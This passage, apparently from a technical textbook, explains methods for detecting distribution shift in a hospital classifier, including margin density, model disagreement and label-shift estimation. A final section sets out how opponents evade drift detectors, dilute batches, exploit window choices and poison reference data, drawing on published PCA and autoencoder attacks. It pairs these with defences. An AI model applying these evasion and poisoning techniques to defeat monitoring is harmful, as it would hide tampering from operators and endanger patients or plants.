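Margin density is much better at detecting the rise in borderline patients, because it concentrates on the one direction the classifier uses. It also doesn't respond to the ignored sensor. However, it raises an alarm when patients become easier to classify, and it is as useless as T² after the new guideline. The hospital could avoid alarms on easier patients by using only the upper limit, but Sethi and Kantardzic advise against this because accuracy fell as the margin emptied in some of their experiments.

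Their results on simple artificial data follow a similar pattern. They moved one group of points towards the boundary in one test and the same distance away from it in another, and HDDDM's distance measure was 0.58 both times. Moving the group towards the boundary raised the support vector machine's error by five percentage points and its margin density by 42. Moving it away left the error the same and changed the margin density by only four percentage points.

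MD3 can also miss a harmful change that an ordinary input alarm would catch. In one experiment, the data moved so far that the classifier misclassified many points with high confidence. Its error rose by 50 percentage points, but few of the data points fell in the margin, so the margin density changed by only five percentage points. HDDDM's distance measure reached 0.69, higher than in the other shifts of the same data. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such extreme changes rare, but an operator can easily guard against them by also running a distance alarm.

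A more realistic test used six ordinary datasets and, halfway through each, swapped the values of some features within one class. Swapping the features most useful for classification reduced accuracy. Both versions of MD3 detected every case with one false alarm each, while HDDDM detected every case with six false alarms. Swapping the least useful features barely affected accuracy, but HDDDM raised 12 alarms and MD3 raised none.

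On the four spam, phishing and intrusion streams, each version of MD3 raised six alarms, four of them justified, while HDDDM raised 12, five of them justified. MD3 needed labels for about 11% of the data on average, and HDDDM needed nearly 20%. But on the phishing stream, MD3 found only one drop in accuracy, while the fully labelled detector found two. The sample is small, but a detector that raises fewer alarms can also miss real drops in accuracy.

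Sethi and Kantardzic claim that MD3 can indirectly track changes in P(Y|X) that affect some of the useful features but not the others. Suppose a spammer stops using suspicious words but still sends from a suspicious address. The features then point to different answers, which puts the message in the margin. This only works if the classifier relies on many features. MD3 raised no alarm on the phishing stream when Sethi and Kantardzic tested it with a form of logistic regression that uses as few features as possible.

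In this example the inputs have changed, since ordinary words rarely appeared with a suspicious address before. Swapping features within a class also changed both the inputs and their relation to the labels. None of these experiments tested the hospital's guideline problem, but the proof above covers it by showing that the distribution of the margin density stays the same if the inputs do.

### Disagreement between models

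A classifier can be confidently wrong about inputs unlike any it was trained on, which is why MD3 failed on the extreme shift. Other models that fit the training data equally well may give different answers on those inputs. Nguyen and colleagues' detector, D3M, measures this disagreement.

D3M requires a classifier whose last layer is Bayesian. For each input, this layer produces a probability distribution over outputs, and D3M can draw many alternative answers from it. The deployed model uses the average. Before deployment, D3M takes a batch of held-out inputs from the reference period, draws several alternative sets of predictions, and finds the set that disagrees most with the deployed model. It records that disagreement rate and repeats the process with many batches.

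Suppose, with invented numbers, that the highest disagreement in a batch is usually about 12% and exceeds 18% in only one batch out of 20. If it reaches 24% in a new batch, D3M raises an alarm at the 5% level. D3M needs no labels and no access to the training data after deployment, which helps if privacy rules prevent the operator from keeping patient records.

The alternatives differ only in the last layer, so they tend to agree too much. D3M therefore draws each predicted label at random from the model's probabilities instead of taking the most likely one. The operator has to tune the amount of randomness, and a bad choice can raise the false-alarm rate.

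Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other detectors on three datasets with shifts known to harm accuracy: Camelyon17, CIFAR-10.1 and heart disease records from different hospitals. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, trains new models during monitoring to disagree as much as possible with the deployed one. This takes more computing and requires the training data. The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm with 10, 20 and 50 new inputs at a 10% significance level.

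| Detector | Heart disease records | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis variant | 11%, 36%, 66% | 5%, 3%, 4% | 16%, 40%, 89% |
| Detectron | 24%, 57%, 82% | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% |
| D3M | 38%, 25%, 69% | 40%, 45%, 74% | 89%, 93%, 99% |

Disagreement was clearly better than distance on the two image collections, especially on CIFAR-10.1. The heart disease results are less convincing. D3M's detection rate with 20 patients was 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points over ten runs, so an operator could get a very good or a very bad detector depending on the random seed. The averages also include only runs in which D3M's false alarm rate on familiar data was below 10%.

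The hospital records are the best evidence that disagreement reduces unnecessary audits. In the half-years after 2018, when the patients changed but the model's accuracy hardly did, D3M raised few alarms while the distance detectors raised many. D3M still detected the artificial age shift about as well as the best of the other detectors. The comparison covers one model in one medical setting, but it used the sort of gradual change that is likely after deployment.

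The theory behind D3M is weaker than these results. It assumes that each input has one correct label and that this label is the same before and after deployment, which excludes concept drift. Under these assumptions, a loss of accuracy implies disagreement if the models considered include the true labelling rule, because that rule fits the old data perfectly and disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new data. But disagreement can occur without a loss, because the alternative model may be the one that is wrong.

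Nguyen and colleagues try to close this gap by also requiring disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new data, and ε is the deployed model's original error. The models disagree on a fixed set of inputs, so disagreement rises only if that set becomes more probable, and its probability can rise by at most κ. The condition therefore can't be met unless κ and ε are both zero. D3M may well filter out harmless changes in practice, but this part of the theory doesn't guarantee that an alarm means a loss of accuracy.

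The paper also proves that D3M can miss a harmful shift if the alternatives already disagreed just as much on the old data. Its chance of raising an alarm is then at most roughly its false-alarm rate, even with a very large batch. Training a more accurate model makes this less likely, but the hospital can improve accuracy only so far because the measurements of its ill and healthy patients overlap.

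After the new guideline, D3M would draw its alternative models from the same distribution as before and apply them to the same kinds of patients, so their disagreement would not change. Disagreement can reveal the loss of accuracy only if at least one of the models is trained on labels collected after the guideline took effect. CDSeer, which Pham and colleagues developed at Ericsson and Concordia University, trains a second model, called an inspector, on recent labels. It groups recent inputs into clusters, has experts label a small sample from each, and extends those labels to similar inputs. It raises an alarm when the inspector and the deployed model disagree more often than before.

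On one of Ericsson's own datasets, Pham and colleagues report that CDSeer had 57.1% better precision than an earlier detector that also used some labels, while using 99% fewer labels. CDSeer can detect the guideline change because experts keep labelling new cases whether or not the inputs have changed. It needs fewer labels because it infers the rest from similar cases, on the assumption that patients in the same cluster usually have the same diagnosis. That assumption would often be wrong for the hospital's borderline patients, which would make their inferred labels unreliable.

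## Label shift: when the mix of classes changes

Unlike the new guideline, label shift changes the overall distribution of the patients' measurements, but T² often misses it. If the share of ill patients at the hospital rose from 10% to 15%, the daily batch T² would raise an alarm on only about one day in 14.

### How far the inputs move

We rescale the measurements so that the variance within each class is 1 in every direction. π is the old share of ill patients, Δπ is the change in that share, and D is the distance between the class means, which is 2.5 for the hospital. The overall mean moves by Δπ × D along the line between the class means. If the share of ill patients rises from 10% to 15%, the mean moves by 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.125.

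T² compares this with the spread of all the patients together, which is wider than the spread within one class because the classes have different means. Along the line between them, the variance is

1 + π(1 − π)D² = 1 + 0.09 × 6.25 = 1.5625

The noncentrality is therefore

n(Δπ)²D² / (1 + π(1 − π)D²)

For the hospital, this is n(Δπ)² × 4. With 500 patients, the rise to 15% gives 500 × 0.0025 × 4 = 5, so the average T² goes from 20 to about 25, an increase smaller than the ordinary variation between days.

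The factor of 4 depends on how well the measurements separate the classes. It would be only 0.92 if D were 1, and no value of D could raise it above 1/(π(1 − π)), or 11.1, the value the hospital would get if it knew every diagnosis. Experiments in *When to Trust a PFN* show how overlap between classes affects another input-only detector. After a large change in class proportions, the detector's AUROC was between 0.92 and 1.00 on seven of ten datasets and below 0.6 on two whose classes overlap heavily. On the tenth, the detector was unreliable even without a shift.

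### Why one number beats 20

The hospital could instead count the patients its classifier flags. The classifier normally flags 12.5% of patients, which is 62 or 63 a day. An alarm that goes off when the count is 43 or fewer, or 82 or more, has a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The table compares this count with T² for a batch of 500, also at a 1% false-alarm rate. The column headed "T², score only" applies T² to a single number, the score that best separates the classes.

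| Share of ill patients | Noncentrality of T² | T², 20 measurements | T², score only | Share of positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 15% | 5 | 7% | 38% | 48% |
| 20% | 20 | 55% | 95% | 98% |
| 2% | 12.8 | 26% | 88% | 97% |

(These figures allow for the fact that a new mix of patients also has a slightly different spread.)

The score contains all the information about the shift in the mean, so dropping the other 19 dimensions leaves the noncentrality at 5. But those dimensions no longer add noise, and the control limit falls from 37.6 to 6.6. Counting flags does better still. Its noncentrality is

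n(Δπ)² × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / [q(1 − q)]

where q is the normal share of positive predictions. The factor is 0.75² / (0.125 × 0.875) = 5.1 instead of 4. Most of the variation in the average score comes from ordinary differences among healthy patients, and the cut-off discards nearly all of it.

In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove that under label shift, the shares of the predicted classes change if and only if the shares of the true classes do. The classifier needn't be accurate, but its average predictions must differ enough between classes to tell them apart. In an MNIST experiment with half of the fives removed, a test on a small network's predictions detected the shift more often than a kernel test on the raw pixels, and nearly as often as a test on the true labels.

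Small changes in the mix are still hard to detect. Rabanser and colleagues removed 10%, 50% or all of one class from their image collections. Separate tests on the class probabilities detected 33% of these shifts with 500 images and 70% with 10,000, while an untrained autoencoder with MMD detected 17% with 500. Removing 10% of one of ten equally sized classes only lowers its share from 10% to 9.1%, so the low rates aren't surprising.

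*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared tests on a model's predictions with tests on image features, using chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. The prediction tests were much better at detecting changes in the proportion of ill patients, but they caught fewer than 5% of changes in the balance of men and women on the chest X-rays. With 250 mammogram exams, they caught 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while the feature tests caught at least 80%, except when the network producing the features was untrained. A hospital that wants to detect changes in the proportion of ill patients as well as changes in scanners or patient demographics should run both kinds of test.

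The limits of 43 and 82 assume that the underlying share of ill patients is exactly 10% every day. If that share normally varied with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the false-alarm rate would roughly double. As with T², the hospital can use the variation between its reference days to set wider limits.

### Which errors increase

A change in the mix affects the classifier's errors even though its sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.80 and 0.95.

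| Share of ill patients | Accuracy | Ill patients missed per day | Healthy patients flagged per day | Flagged patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94.7% | 2 | 24.5 | 25% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 10 | 22.5 | 64% |
| 20% | 92.0% | 20 | 20 | 80% |

When 20% of patients are ill, missed cases double but accuracy falls by only 1.5 percentage points, because there are fewer healthy patients to flag wrongly. The hospital's $14,160 audit would detect that fall only about a third of the time. When 2% are ill, accuracy rises even though three-quarters of the flags are wrong, so an audit that checked only for a fall in accuracy would almost never raise an alarm. An audit therefore has to count missed cases and false positives separately.

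*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for detecting early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, lists three things that need attention when the proportion of ill patients changes: the predicted probabilities, the rule that turns them into decisions, and the assessment of performance. The performance assessment can mislead a hospital before deployment. If the developer had tested the hospital's classifier on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, 94% of its positive results would have been correct, compared with 64% in normal use.

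### Black-box shift estimation

The hospital can also estimate the new share of ill patients from the model's predictions. Counting the flags usually gives the wrong share, because the count includes false positives and leaves out missed cases. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call this method "classify and count" and treat it as the baseline any serious method should beat. At the hospital, it would give 12.5% when the true share is 10%, and 6.5% when the true share is 2%. It happens to be right when the true share is 20%, because the 20 missed cases and 20 false positives cancel.

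Lipton and colleagues' method, black-box shift estimation, corrects for both kinds of error. It starts with a confusion matrix C, which the hospital estimates from labelled reference patients who played no part in training:

| | Truly ill | Truly healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Cleared | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Next, the hospital runs the classifier on new, unlabelled patients and records the shares flagged and cleared. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) writes these shares as q̃ and the unknown shares of ill and healthy patients as q. Under label shift, the classifier flags the same proportion of each class as before, which means that

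q̃ = Cq, and therefore q = C⁻¹q̃

With two classes, this reduces to

new share of ill patients = (share flagged − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05)

If the classifier flags 100 of 500 patients, the estimate is (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 20%. If the confusion matrix is exact, the margin of error is about 4.7 percentage points for one day's patients and 1.8 for a week's.

The matrix is often far from exact. With only about 35 ill patients, the hospital's usual audit could easily estimate the sensitivity as 0.67 instead of 0.80. The same 100 flags would then give an estimate of 24%. When illness is rare, errors in the specificity are worse. If the hospital thought the specificity was 0.93 and saw 6.5% of patients flagged, the formula would return a negative share of ill patients. Lipton and colleagues replace negative values with zero when they use the results to retrain a classifier.

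The method fails if the classifier flags ill and healthy patients equally often, because the denominator is then zero. For more than two classes, the error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove grows as the matrix gets closer to having no inverse. They suggest merging classes that are hard to distinguish, or using predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. No method can help if the inputs of one class look exactly like a mixture of the others. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) excludes this case by requiring the classes' input distributions to be linearly independent.

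The main alternative is maximum likelihood. The hospital starts from the old share of 10%, computes each new patient's probability of illness given that share, takes the average as the new share, and repeats until the share stops changing. This uses more information than counting flags, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that the method relies on reasonably accurate probabilities, an assumption that later papers rarely mention. Black-box shift estimation works even with badly calibrated predictions. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) keeps the black-box equation but constructs a confidence region for the change in each class's share, valid for samples of limited size. A hospital with only 35 confirmed cases would find that more useful than a single estimate.

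Once the hospital has an estimate it trusts, it can adjust the classifier without retraining. The original cut-off flags patients whose chance of illness is at least 23%, which makes sense if one missed case is about as bad as three false positives. To keep that 23% threshold when 20% of patients are ill, the hospital has to lower the cut-off from 1.64 to 1.32 standard deviations above the healthy mean. It then misses about 12 ill patients a day instead of 20, and wrongly flags 37 healthy ones instead of 20. Accuracy falls from 92% to about 90%, but the classifier is more useful because missed cases matter more than false positives. Lipton and colleagues, who correct by retraining on reweighted data, recommend correcting only after a test has detected a shift, because an unnecessary correction may make the classifier worse.

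### When inputs within a class also change

The estimate depends on P(X|Y) staying the same. Suppose a calibration fault raises everybody's score by 0.3 standard deviations while the share of ill patients stays at 10%. The classifier now flags 84 patients a day, and black-box shift estimation puts the share of ill patients at 16%. The correct response is to repair the instrument. If the hospital instead lowers its cut-off to match this estimate, it will flag 57 healthy patients a day, up from 40 with the fault alone and 22 or 23 before the fault.

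A covariate shift also makes the estimate wrong. When the hospital's share of borderline patients rises from 18% to 30%, the classifier flags about 16% of patients, and the method gives an estimate of 15% ill, but the true figure is 12%. If the hospital assumed label shift, it would expect an accuracy of 92.8%, but the actual accuracy is 90.2%.

Under covariate shift, the hospital could instead average each new patient's probability of illness given their full measurements. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) warns against first reducing those measurements to something simpler, such as the classifier's yes-or-no answer. In the borderline example, patients with the same measurements are as likely to be ill as before, but the share of flagged patients who are ill drops from 64% to 57%.

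Even a real change in the proportion of ill patients may not be pure label shift. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) considers illnesses whose frequency changes differently in different groups. If a disease spreads only among older people, the average ill patient becomes older, so P(X|Y) changes even though the symptoms at each age are the same. The paper makes the weaker assumption that the distribution of symptoms given both age and diagnosis stays fixed, while the proportion of ill people can change differently at different ages.

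González and colleagues tested six estimators on several kinds of simulated shift. Many that worked well under label shift did badly under other kinds, and none was reliable under all of them. Researchers have mostly tested such methods by resampling the classes to new proportions, which keeps the inputs within each class the same. Good results on those tests are therefore weak evidence that the assumption holds in a hospital.

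### Distinguishing label shift from other changes

Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that needs no new labels. The hospital reweights its reference patients to match the estimated proportions, then compares their features with those of the new patients. After the calibration fault, the estimate of 16% ill implies an average score of 0.39, but the new patients average 0.55. The hospital could see this gap clearly in a few days of data and would know that label shift was not the whole explanation.

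Roschewitz and colleagues turn this idea into an automatic procedure. After an alarm, the procedure estimates the new class proportions and resamples the reference images to match. If the image features no longer differ significantly, it attributes the change to the proportions alone. If they still differ, it attributes the alarm to a change in the images themselves, and compares the predictions before and after resampling to check whether the proportions changed as well. Roschewitz and colleagues report that the procedure distinguished these cases accurately on all three types of medical image. With a small batch, though, the difference may be non-significant only because the test has too little power to detect a change in the images.

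Some changes look identical in the inputs. Suppose a harmless infection makes one healthy patient in nine look exactly like a typical ill one. The measurements then have the same distribution as if illness had doubled to 20%. In both cases, the classifier flags 100 patients a day, every check on the inputs gives the same result, and black-box shift estimation gives an illness rate of 20%. But accuracy would be 92% after a real doubling and only 86% after the infection, with 60 false positives a day.

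According to recent work, determining whether the class mix has changed requires either labels or assumptions. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states that nobody can meaningfully predict the new labels, or even their proportions, without some assumption about the shift. It studies a weaker assumption than pure label shift, one that allows label shift and covariate shift to occur one after the other. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses predictions on unlabelled cases to test whether class proportions have changed. The test's false-alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is, but a change in the inputs is evidence of new proportions only if P(X|Y) is fixed.

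### What a few labels add

A direct test of the proportions needs true labels from before and after the change. Dolin and colleagues note that this test needs fewer labels than a test for concept drift, because the hospital compares only the frequency of each diagnosis. To distinguish 20% illness from 10%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the hospital needs to label about 70 randomly chosen patients. At $40 each, the labels would cost about $2,800, a fifth of the price of the full audit, and would let the hospital tell a real doubling of illness from the harmless infection.

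The hospital may already have a figure in mind, for instance if the regional health authority reports that cases have doubled. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) covers this situation, where someone has proposed a correction in advance and labels arrive one at a time. A simple test of this type starts at 1, multiplies by 2 for each ill patient (0.20/0.10) and by 8/9 for each healthy one (0.80/0.90), and stops if the product reaches 20. If the share of ill patients is still 10%, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the hospital checks. If the share is 20%, reaching 20 takes roughly 70 labels on average. Such a test can support the proposed correction, but according to the paper, it doesn't measure the size of the shift.

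Neither test shows whether the classifier still catches 80% of ill patients. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a related problem, how to give every class its own guarantee of reliable predictions. It finds that if any kind of shift is possible, old labels and new inputs can't determine how the model behaves on each class, but a labelled audit can. The audit costs more when a class is rare. To measure sensitivity to within five percentage points, the hospital needs about 250 ill patients. If 10% of patients are ill, it would have to label about 2,500 random patients to find that many, which would cost $100,000. At 2%, it would have to label about 12,500, which would cost $500,000.

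## Inputs controlled by an opponent

The harmless infection in the previous section made healthy patients look ill by accident, but somebody might do the same on purpose. Suppose outside clinics send the hospital their patients' measurements, and one clinic earns money whenever the classifier flags one of its patients. That clinic has a reason to alter the measurements and hide the changes.

An opponent might attempt evasion, which means choosing inputs that harm the model without setting off the detector. This requires control over some of the current inputs. Baseline poisoning means corrupting the reference data so that the detector treats harmful inputs as normal. It works only if the opponent's inputs later become reference data. An opponent could also set off alarms deliberately to make the hospital waste money on audits, which takes only a few very strange inputs.

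In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) argue that an operator should assume the opponent knows how its detection method works, as cryptographers do with ciphers. They add that anyone who can observe the same kind of data can learn roughly what the detector has learned. The dishonest clinic has genuine patients, so it could estimate the hospital's reference mean and covariance fairly well.

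### Ordinary inputs that change the prediction

T² limits how unusual an input can be before it raises an alarm. It doesn't limit how strongly the model reacts to the input. For a classifier that uses a linear score s(x), the two are related by

|s(x) − s(μ)| ≤ σ × √T²

where σ is the standard deviation of the score among all patients. The hospital's patients have an average score of 0.25 and a σ of 1.25. With a T² limit of 37.6, a patient can have any score from −7.4 to 7.9 without raising an alarm. The classifier's cut-off is 1.64, so this range leaves plenty of room on both sides. For a neural network, even this loose bound doesn't apply, because its output can change sharply between two nearly identical inputs.

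Small changes to a patient's score can fool the hospital's classifier with little or no rise in T², and Q has the same weakness. If the clinic raises a typical healthy patient's score from 0 to 1.7, the classifier flags the patient and T² rises by only 1.3. Hiding an illness is even easier. Lowering a typical ill patient's score from 2.5 to 1.6 is enough, and it reduces T² by about 2, so the altered patient looks more normal than the real one.

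Suppose the opponent alters the inputs for 25 healthy patients a day whom the classifier would have cleared, so that each falls just past the cut-off. Errors rise from 32.5 to 57.5 a day and accuracy falls to 88.5%, but the batch T² raises an alarm on only about 3% of days. Counting flags is a much better defence, because the count rises to 87 or 88 and sets off its alarm on about 80% of days.

An opponent with more access could defeat the count too, for example by swapping the measurements of 25 healthy patients whom the classifier clears with those of 25 ill patients whom it flags. The day's batch would still contain the same 500 inputs, so T², Q, the number of flags and the margin density would not change, but accuracy would fall to 83.5%. The hospital's usual audit of 354 patients would almost certainly reveal the drop, with about 58 errors instead of 23, as long as the opponent couldn't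 also tamper with the confirmatory tests.

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) describes several cases in which other teams evaded detectors that protect industrial plants. One team evaded an autoencoder that monitored a water distribution system, and another kept a detector from catching most of the attacks in a public dataset collected from a water treatment testbed. In both cases, the opponent could send one set of readings to the plant's controller and a different set to the detector.

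According to Kravchik and colleagues, an opponent who controls only some of the sensors may find it very hard to do serious physical damage without setting off an alarm. The clinic is in a similar position in one way, because the hospital's classifier and detector use the same measurements. But the clinic only needs to get patients across a cut-off that many are already close to, rather than overflow a tank.

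### Dilution in a large batch

A batch average can also hide a few extreme inputs. Suppose 1% of the day's patients, or five out of 500, have measurements ten standard deviations from their true values, all in the same direction. The batch mean moves by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 standard deviations. The noncentrality is 500 × 0.1² = 5, so the batch T² raises an alarm only 6–7% of the time. The individual T² values for these five patients average about 120, so a chart for individual patients flags almost all of them.

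The hospital could still overlook the altered patients, because the individual chart also flags about five ordinary patients a day. An alarm that requires 12 flagged patients would go off on only 23% of days. Adding a second, much higher limit solves this problem. If the data are normally distributed, about one ordinary patient in a million has a T² above 66, but nearly all the altered patients do. If the data have heavier tails, the hospital needs a higher limit, which it can choose using its reference patients.

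Individual limits don't help detect the 25 healthy patients whom the opponent moved just past the cut-off, because each one looks ordinary. The hospital can reduce the dilution by grouping patients by source. If all 25 come from a clinic that sends 50 patients a day, a batch T² for that clinic alone raises an alarm on about 75% of days, compared with 3% for the whole hospital. With ten such clinics, the hospital would have to divide its 1% false-alarm rate among ten charts, which would lower the 75% to about 50%. The opponent could spread the altered patients across several clinics, but would then need access to all of them.

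### Drift that cancels out within a window

Most drift detectors compare two windows of data, such as today's patients and the reference patients. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) proves that many of these detectors completely miss certain patterns of drift. The problem lies in the choice of windows, so neither more data nor a better measure of distance helps.

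Suppose patients come from two sources whose measurements differ, and let b(t) be the share from the second source at time t. The mix of patients in a window depends only on the average of b(t) over that window. If the two averages are equal in every pair of windows the detector compares, it finds no difference, however much b(t) varies within each window. Which patterns the detector misses depends on how the operator chooses the windows.

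| Windows compared | Patterns of b(t) that the detector misses |
|---|---|
| Two adjacent sliding windows of equal length | Any pattern that repeats once per window length |
| A fixed reference window and a sliding window | Any pattern that repeats once per sliding window and has the same average as the reference |
| A growing reference window and a sliding window | Any pattern during the initial reference period, followed by a constant share equal to its average |

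These results assume that the detector updates after every input. If it waits for a complete batch, any drift within the batch can go undetected if the average stays the same.

Hinder and colleagues tested this on streams of 1,000 artificial points, using a kernel test and 500 runs for each setup. The smallest p-value in the stream was usually above 0.2 when the theory predicted that the detector would miss the drift, and was close to zero when the theory predicted detection. Only one combination of drift and windows didn't match the prediction.

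An operator can use the theorem to check a detector before deploying it. For every pair of windows, the operator writes an equation that sets the average share in one equal to the average share in the other. If the only solutions are constant shares, the choice of windows can't cause the detector to miss a drift. Any other solution describes a drift that the detector will miss. Adding a second detector helps if the two have no non-constant solution in common. The check also assumes a distance that is zero only for identical distributions, which rules out the batch T² because it compares only means.

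The hospital's daily chart also fails the check on windows. Suppose 10% of the reference patients came from one clinic and arrived evenly throughout the day. If that clinic's patients now all arrive in the evening, they still make up 10% of each day's patients, so the daily chart shows no change. Separate charts for mornings and evenings would reveal the shift, although each would include fewer patients and therefore have less statistical power.

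This kind of drift is less harmful to a fixed classifier than it sounds. If P(Y|X) stays the same and the average mix of patients over the whole window matches the reference, average accuracy over the window also stays the same, though the errors are concentrated at certain times of day. An opponent would gain more by also changing the relation between measurements and illness, but that change can reduce accuracy without any special timing.

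The blind spots can be useful. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network where demand changes at weekends. A detector with one-day windows reacted to the weekends, while one with one-week windows mainly found the leak. A hospital with fewer patients at weekends could choose weekly windows to avoid a false alarm every Saturday, but an opponent could then avoid detection by manipulating inputs in a pattern that repeats every week.

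### Corrupting the reference data

A hospital can't use the same reference data forever, because patients and instruments gradually change. If it adds recent inputs to the reference data without checking them, an opponent can influence what the detector treats as normal.

The classic demonstration is *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), which studied a detector for Abilene, a research network with 12 main nodes. The detector learned four principal components from one week's traffic, measured every five minutes on each of 54 links. The following week, it raised an alarm whenever the Q-statistic exceeded its limit. The simulated opponent controlled one node and planned to flood a route through the network in the second week. To avoid being caught, it sent extra, highly variable traffic along that route during the first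 week.

With clean reference data, the detector missed 4% of the floods. The miss rate doubled when the opponent had increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4%, and reached 24% when the increase was 10%. A slower attack, in which the extra traffic grew by 5% each week for three weeks, gave the opponent a 50% chance of success. These figures describe one old detector on one network, but the weakness is a general property of principal components.

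If an opponent adds enough variance in the direction of a planned attack, the retained components turn towards that direction, and Q responds less to the attack. Rubinstein and colleagues confirmed that keeping more components doesn't solve the problem.

The control limit can rise even if the components don't turn. In the earlier example with two correlated measurements, the discarded component had a variance of 0.1 and the limit for Q was 0.66. If 2% of the reference inputs have a Q of 10, the estimated variance rises to about 0.3 and the limit to about 2, so an input with a Q of 1.5 no longer raises an alarm.

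*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a defence against poisoning that replaces ordinary principal component analysis with a robust version, which limits the influence of extreme values. The resulting detector withstood poisoning much better and raised fewer false alarms on poisoned data.

In the two-measurement example, the hospital could estimate the spread from the median distance to the centre instead of the variance. The median hardly depends on how extreme the most distant inputs are, so the same 2% of corrupted inputs would raise the limit for Q from 0.66 to only about 0.70.

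Robust estimates have drawbacks, though. With normally distributed data, estimating the spread from the median distance takes about 2.7 times as many inputs to be as precise as the usual estimate. A robust method may also discard data from genuine patients who are unusual. Only 10% of the hospital's patients are ill, so if a method gave little weight to the most extreme 10%, its estimates might mostly reflect healthy patients.

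### How much of the data an opponent needs

Kloft and Laskov calculate how far an opponent can move a simple detector that measures each input's distance from the average of past inputs. The detector raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a fixed radius and otherwise updates its average with the input. The opponent's best strategy is to push the average steadily in one direction until the detector accepts the planned attack. The table shows the fewest inputs the opponent needs if the detector starts with 1,000 inputs.

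| Detector and opponent | To move the average by one radius | To move it by three radii |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers every input; opponent supplies all new data | 1,718 | 19,086 |
| Remembers a fixed number; opponent supplies all new data | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Remembers a fixed number; opponent supplies 5% of new data | Impossible on average | Impossible on average |

A detector whose memory covers all past inputs is hard to poison because each new input has less influence than the one before. For the same reason, it adapts very slowly to genuine changes. With a fixed memory, the opponent's progress is proportional to the number of inputs it sends.

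The opponent does much worse when genuine inputs keep arriving, because they pull the average back. If the opponent supplies a share ν of the data, the average displacement can never exceed

ν / (1 − ν)

radii, no matter how long the poisoning continues. For a 5% share, this is 0.053 radii. The formula assumes that the detector accepts all the genuine inputs. If it starts to reject them, it loses the data that would pull it back, so Kloft and Laskov recommend stopping the updates whenever the false-alarm rate gets too high. In practice, the operator can hold new data for a day or so and check the rate before the detector learns from them.

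In a test of the theory on 2,950 real requests to a web server and 20 types of attack, the opponent needed to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack, the formula gave a minimum of 15.2%, and in a simulation the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic but failed with 14%. These are large shares of a busy website's traffic, but a clinic could easily supply 5% or more of a hospital's patients.

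If the hospital used this kind of detector to keep each input within 6.1 standard deviations of normal (the square root of the individual chart's T² limit), a clinic with a 5% share could move the average by at most 0.32 standard deviations. The clinic couldn't do so quickly, because the batch T² chart would almost certainly raise an alarm on the first day that 5% of patients were that extreme.

These bounds don't fully cover T² and Q because Kloft and Laskov keep the radius fixed, whereas a hospital that updates its covariance matrix also changes its control limits. Suppose the hospital repeatedly re-estimates the limit for Q in the two-measurement example, using only inputs that raised no alarm, and the opponent controls a share of those inputs and keeps them just below the current limit. If we ignore the few genuine inputs above the limit, a 5% share eventually raises the limit from 0.66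 to 0.94, and a 10% share raises it to about 1.8. Above a share of about 15%, the limit keeps rising. So excluding inputs that raise an alarm helps, but it isn't enough.

Slow poisoning is dangerous for the same reason. Suppose the hospital compares each day's batch with the average of the previous 100 days, and an opponent moves the mean by 0.001 standard deviations a day. The average lags about 50 days behind, so it differs from the current mean by only 0.05 standard deviations, too little for the batch T² to detect reliably. After a year, the mean has moved by 0.365 standard deviations, and a chart that still used the original reference data would raise an alarm almost every day.

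The hospital can defend itself by keeping a permanent copy of the original reference data and running both charts. Many alarms from the permanent chart may only reflect natural changes in the patients. The hospital should obtain labels before it accepts the new data as normal, because the detector can't distinguish a natural change from a deliberate one.

### Autoencoders under poisoning

Later experiments at first suggested that autoencoders were much harder to poison. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) used data from a small water treatment plant in Singapore, built for security research. In each of ten recorded attacks, an opponent falsified sensor readings, for example by reporting a low water level so that the plant would overfill a tank. The detector regularly retrained its autoencoder, but only on new readings that had raised no alarm.

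The simulated opponent knew everything about the detector but could hide only four of the ten attacks, and only after making them smaller. The researchers then blocked three of the four by giving the autoencoder two more related sensors, and the fourth by halving the alarm threshold. They concluded that autoencoders are robust when physical laws link the sensors' readings, because false readings from one sensor then conflict with the others.

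The follow-up study by Kravchik and colleagues, which retested seven of the ten attacks, was much less reassuring. The simpler of their two poisoning methods hid all seven when the autoencoder processed two consecutive readings at a time, and six when it processed 10, 20 or 30. Two of the attacks that extra sensors had blocked in the first study now succeeded against detectors with the same four sensors.

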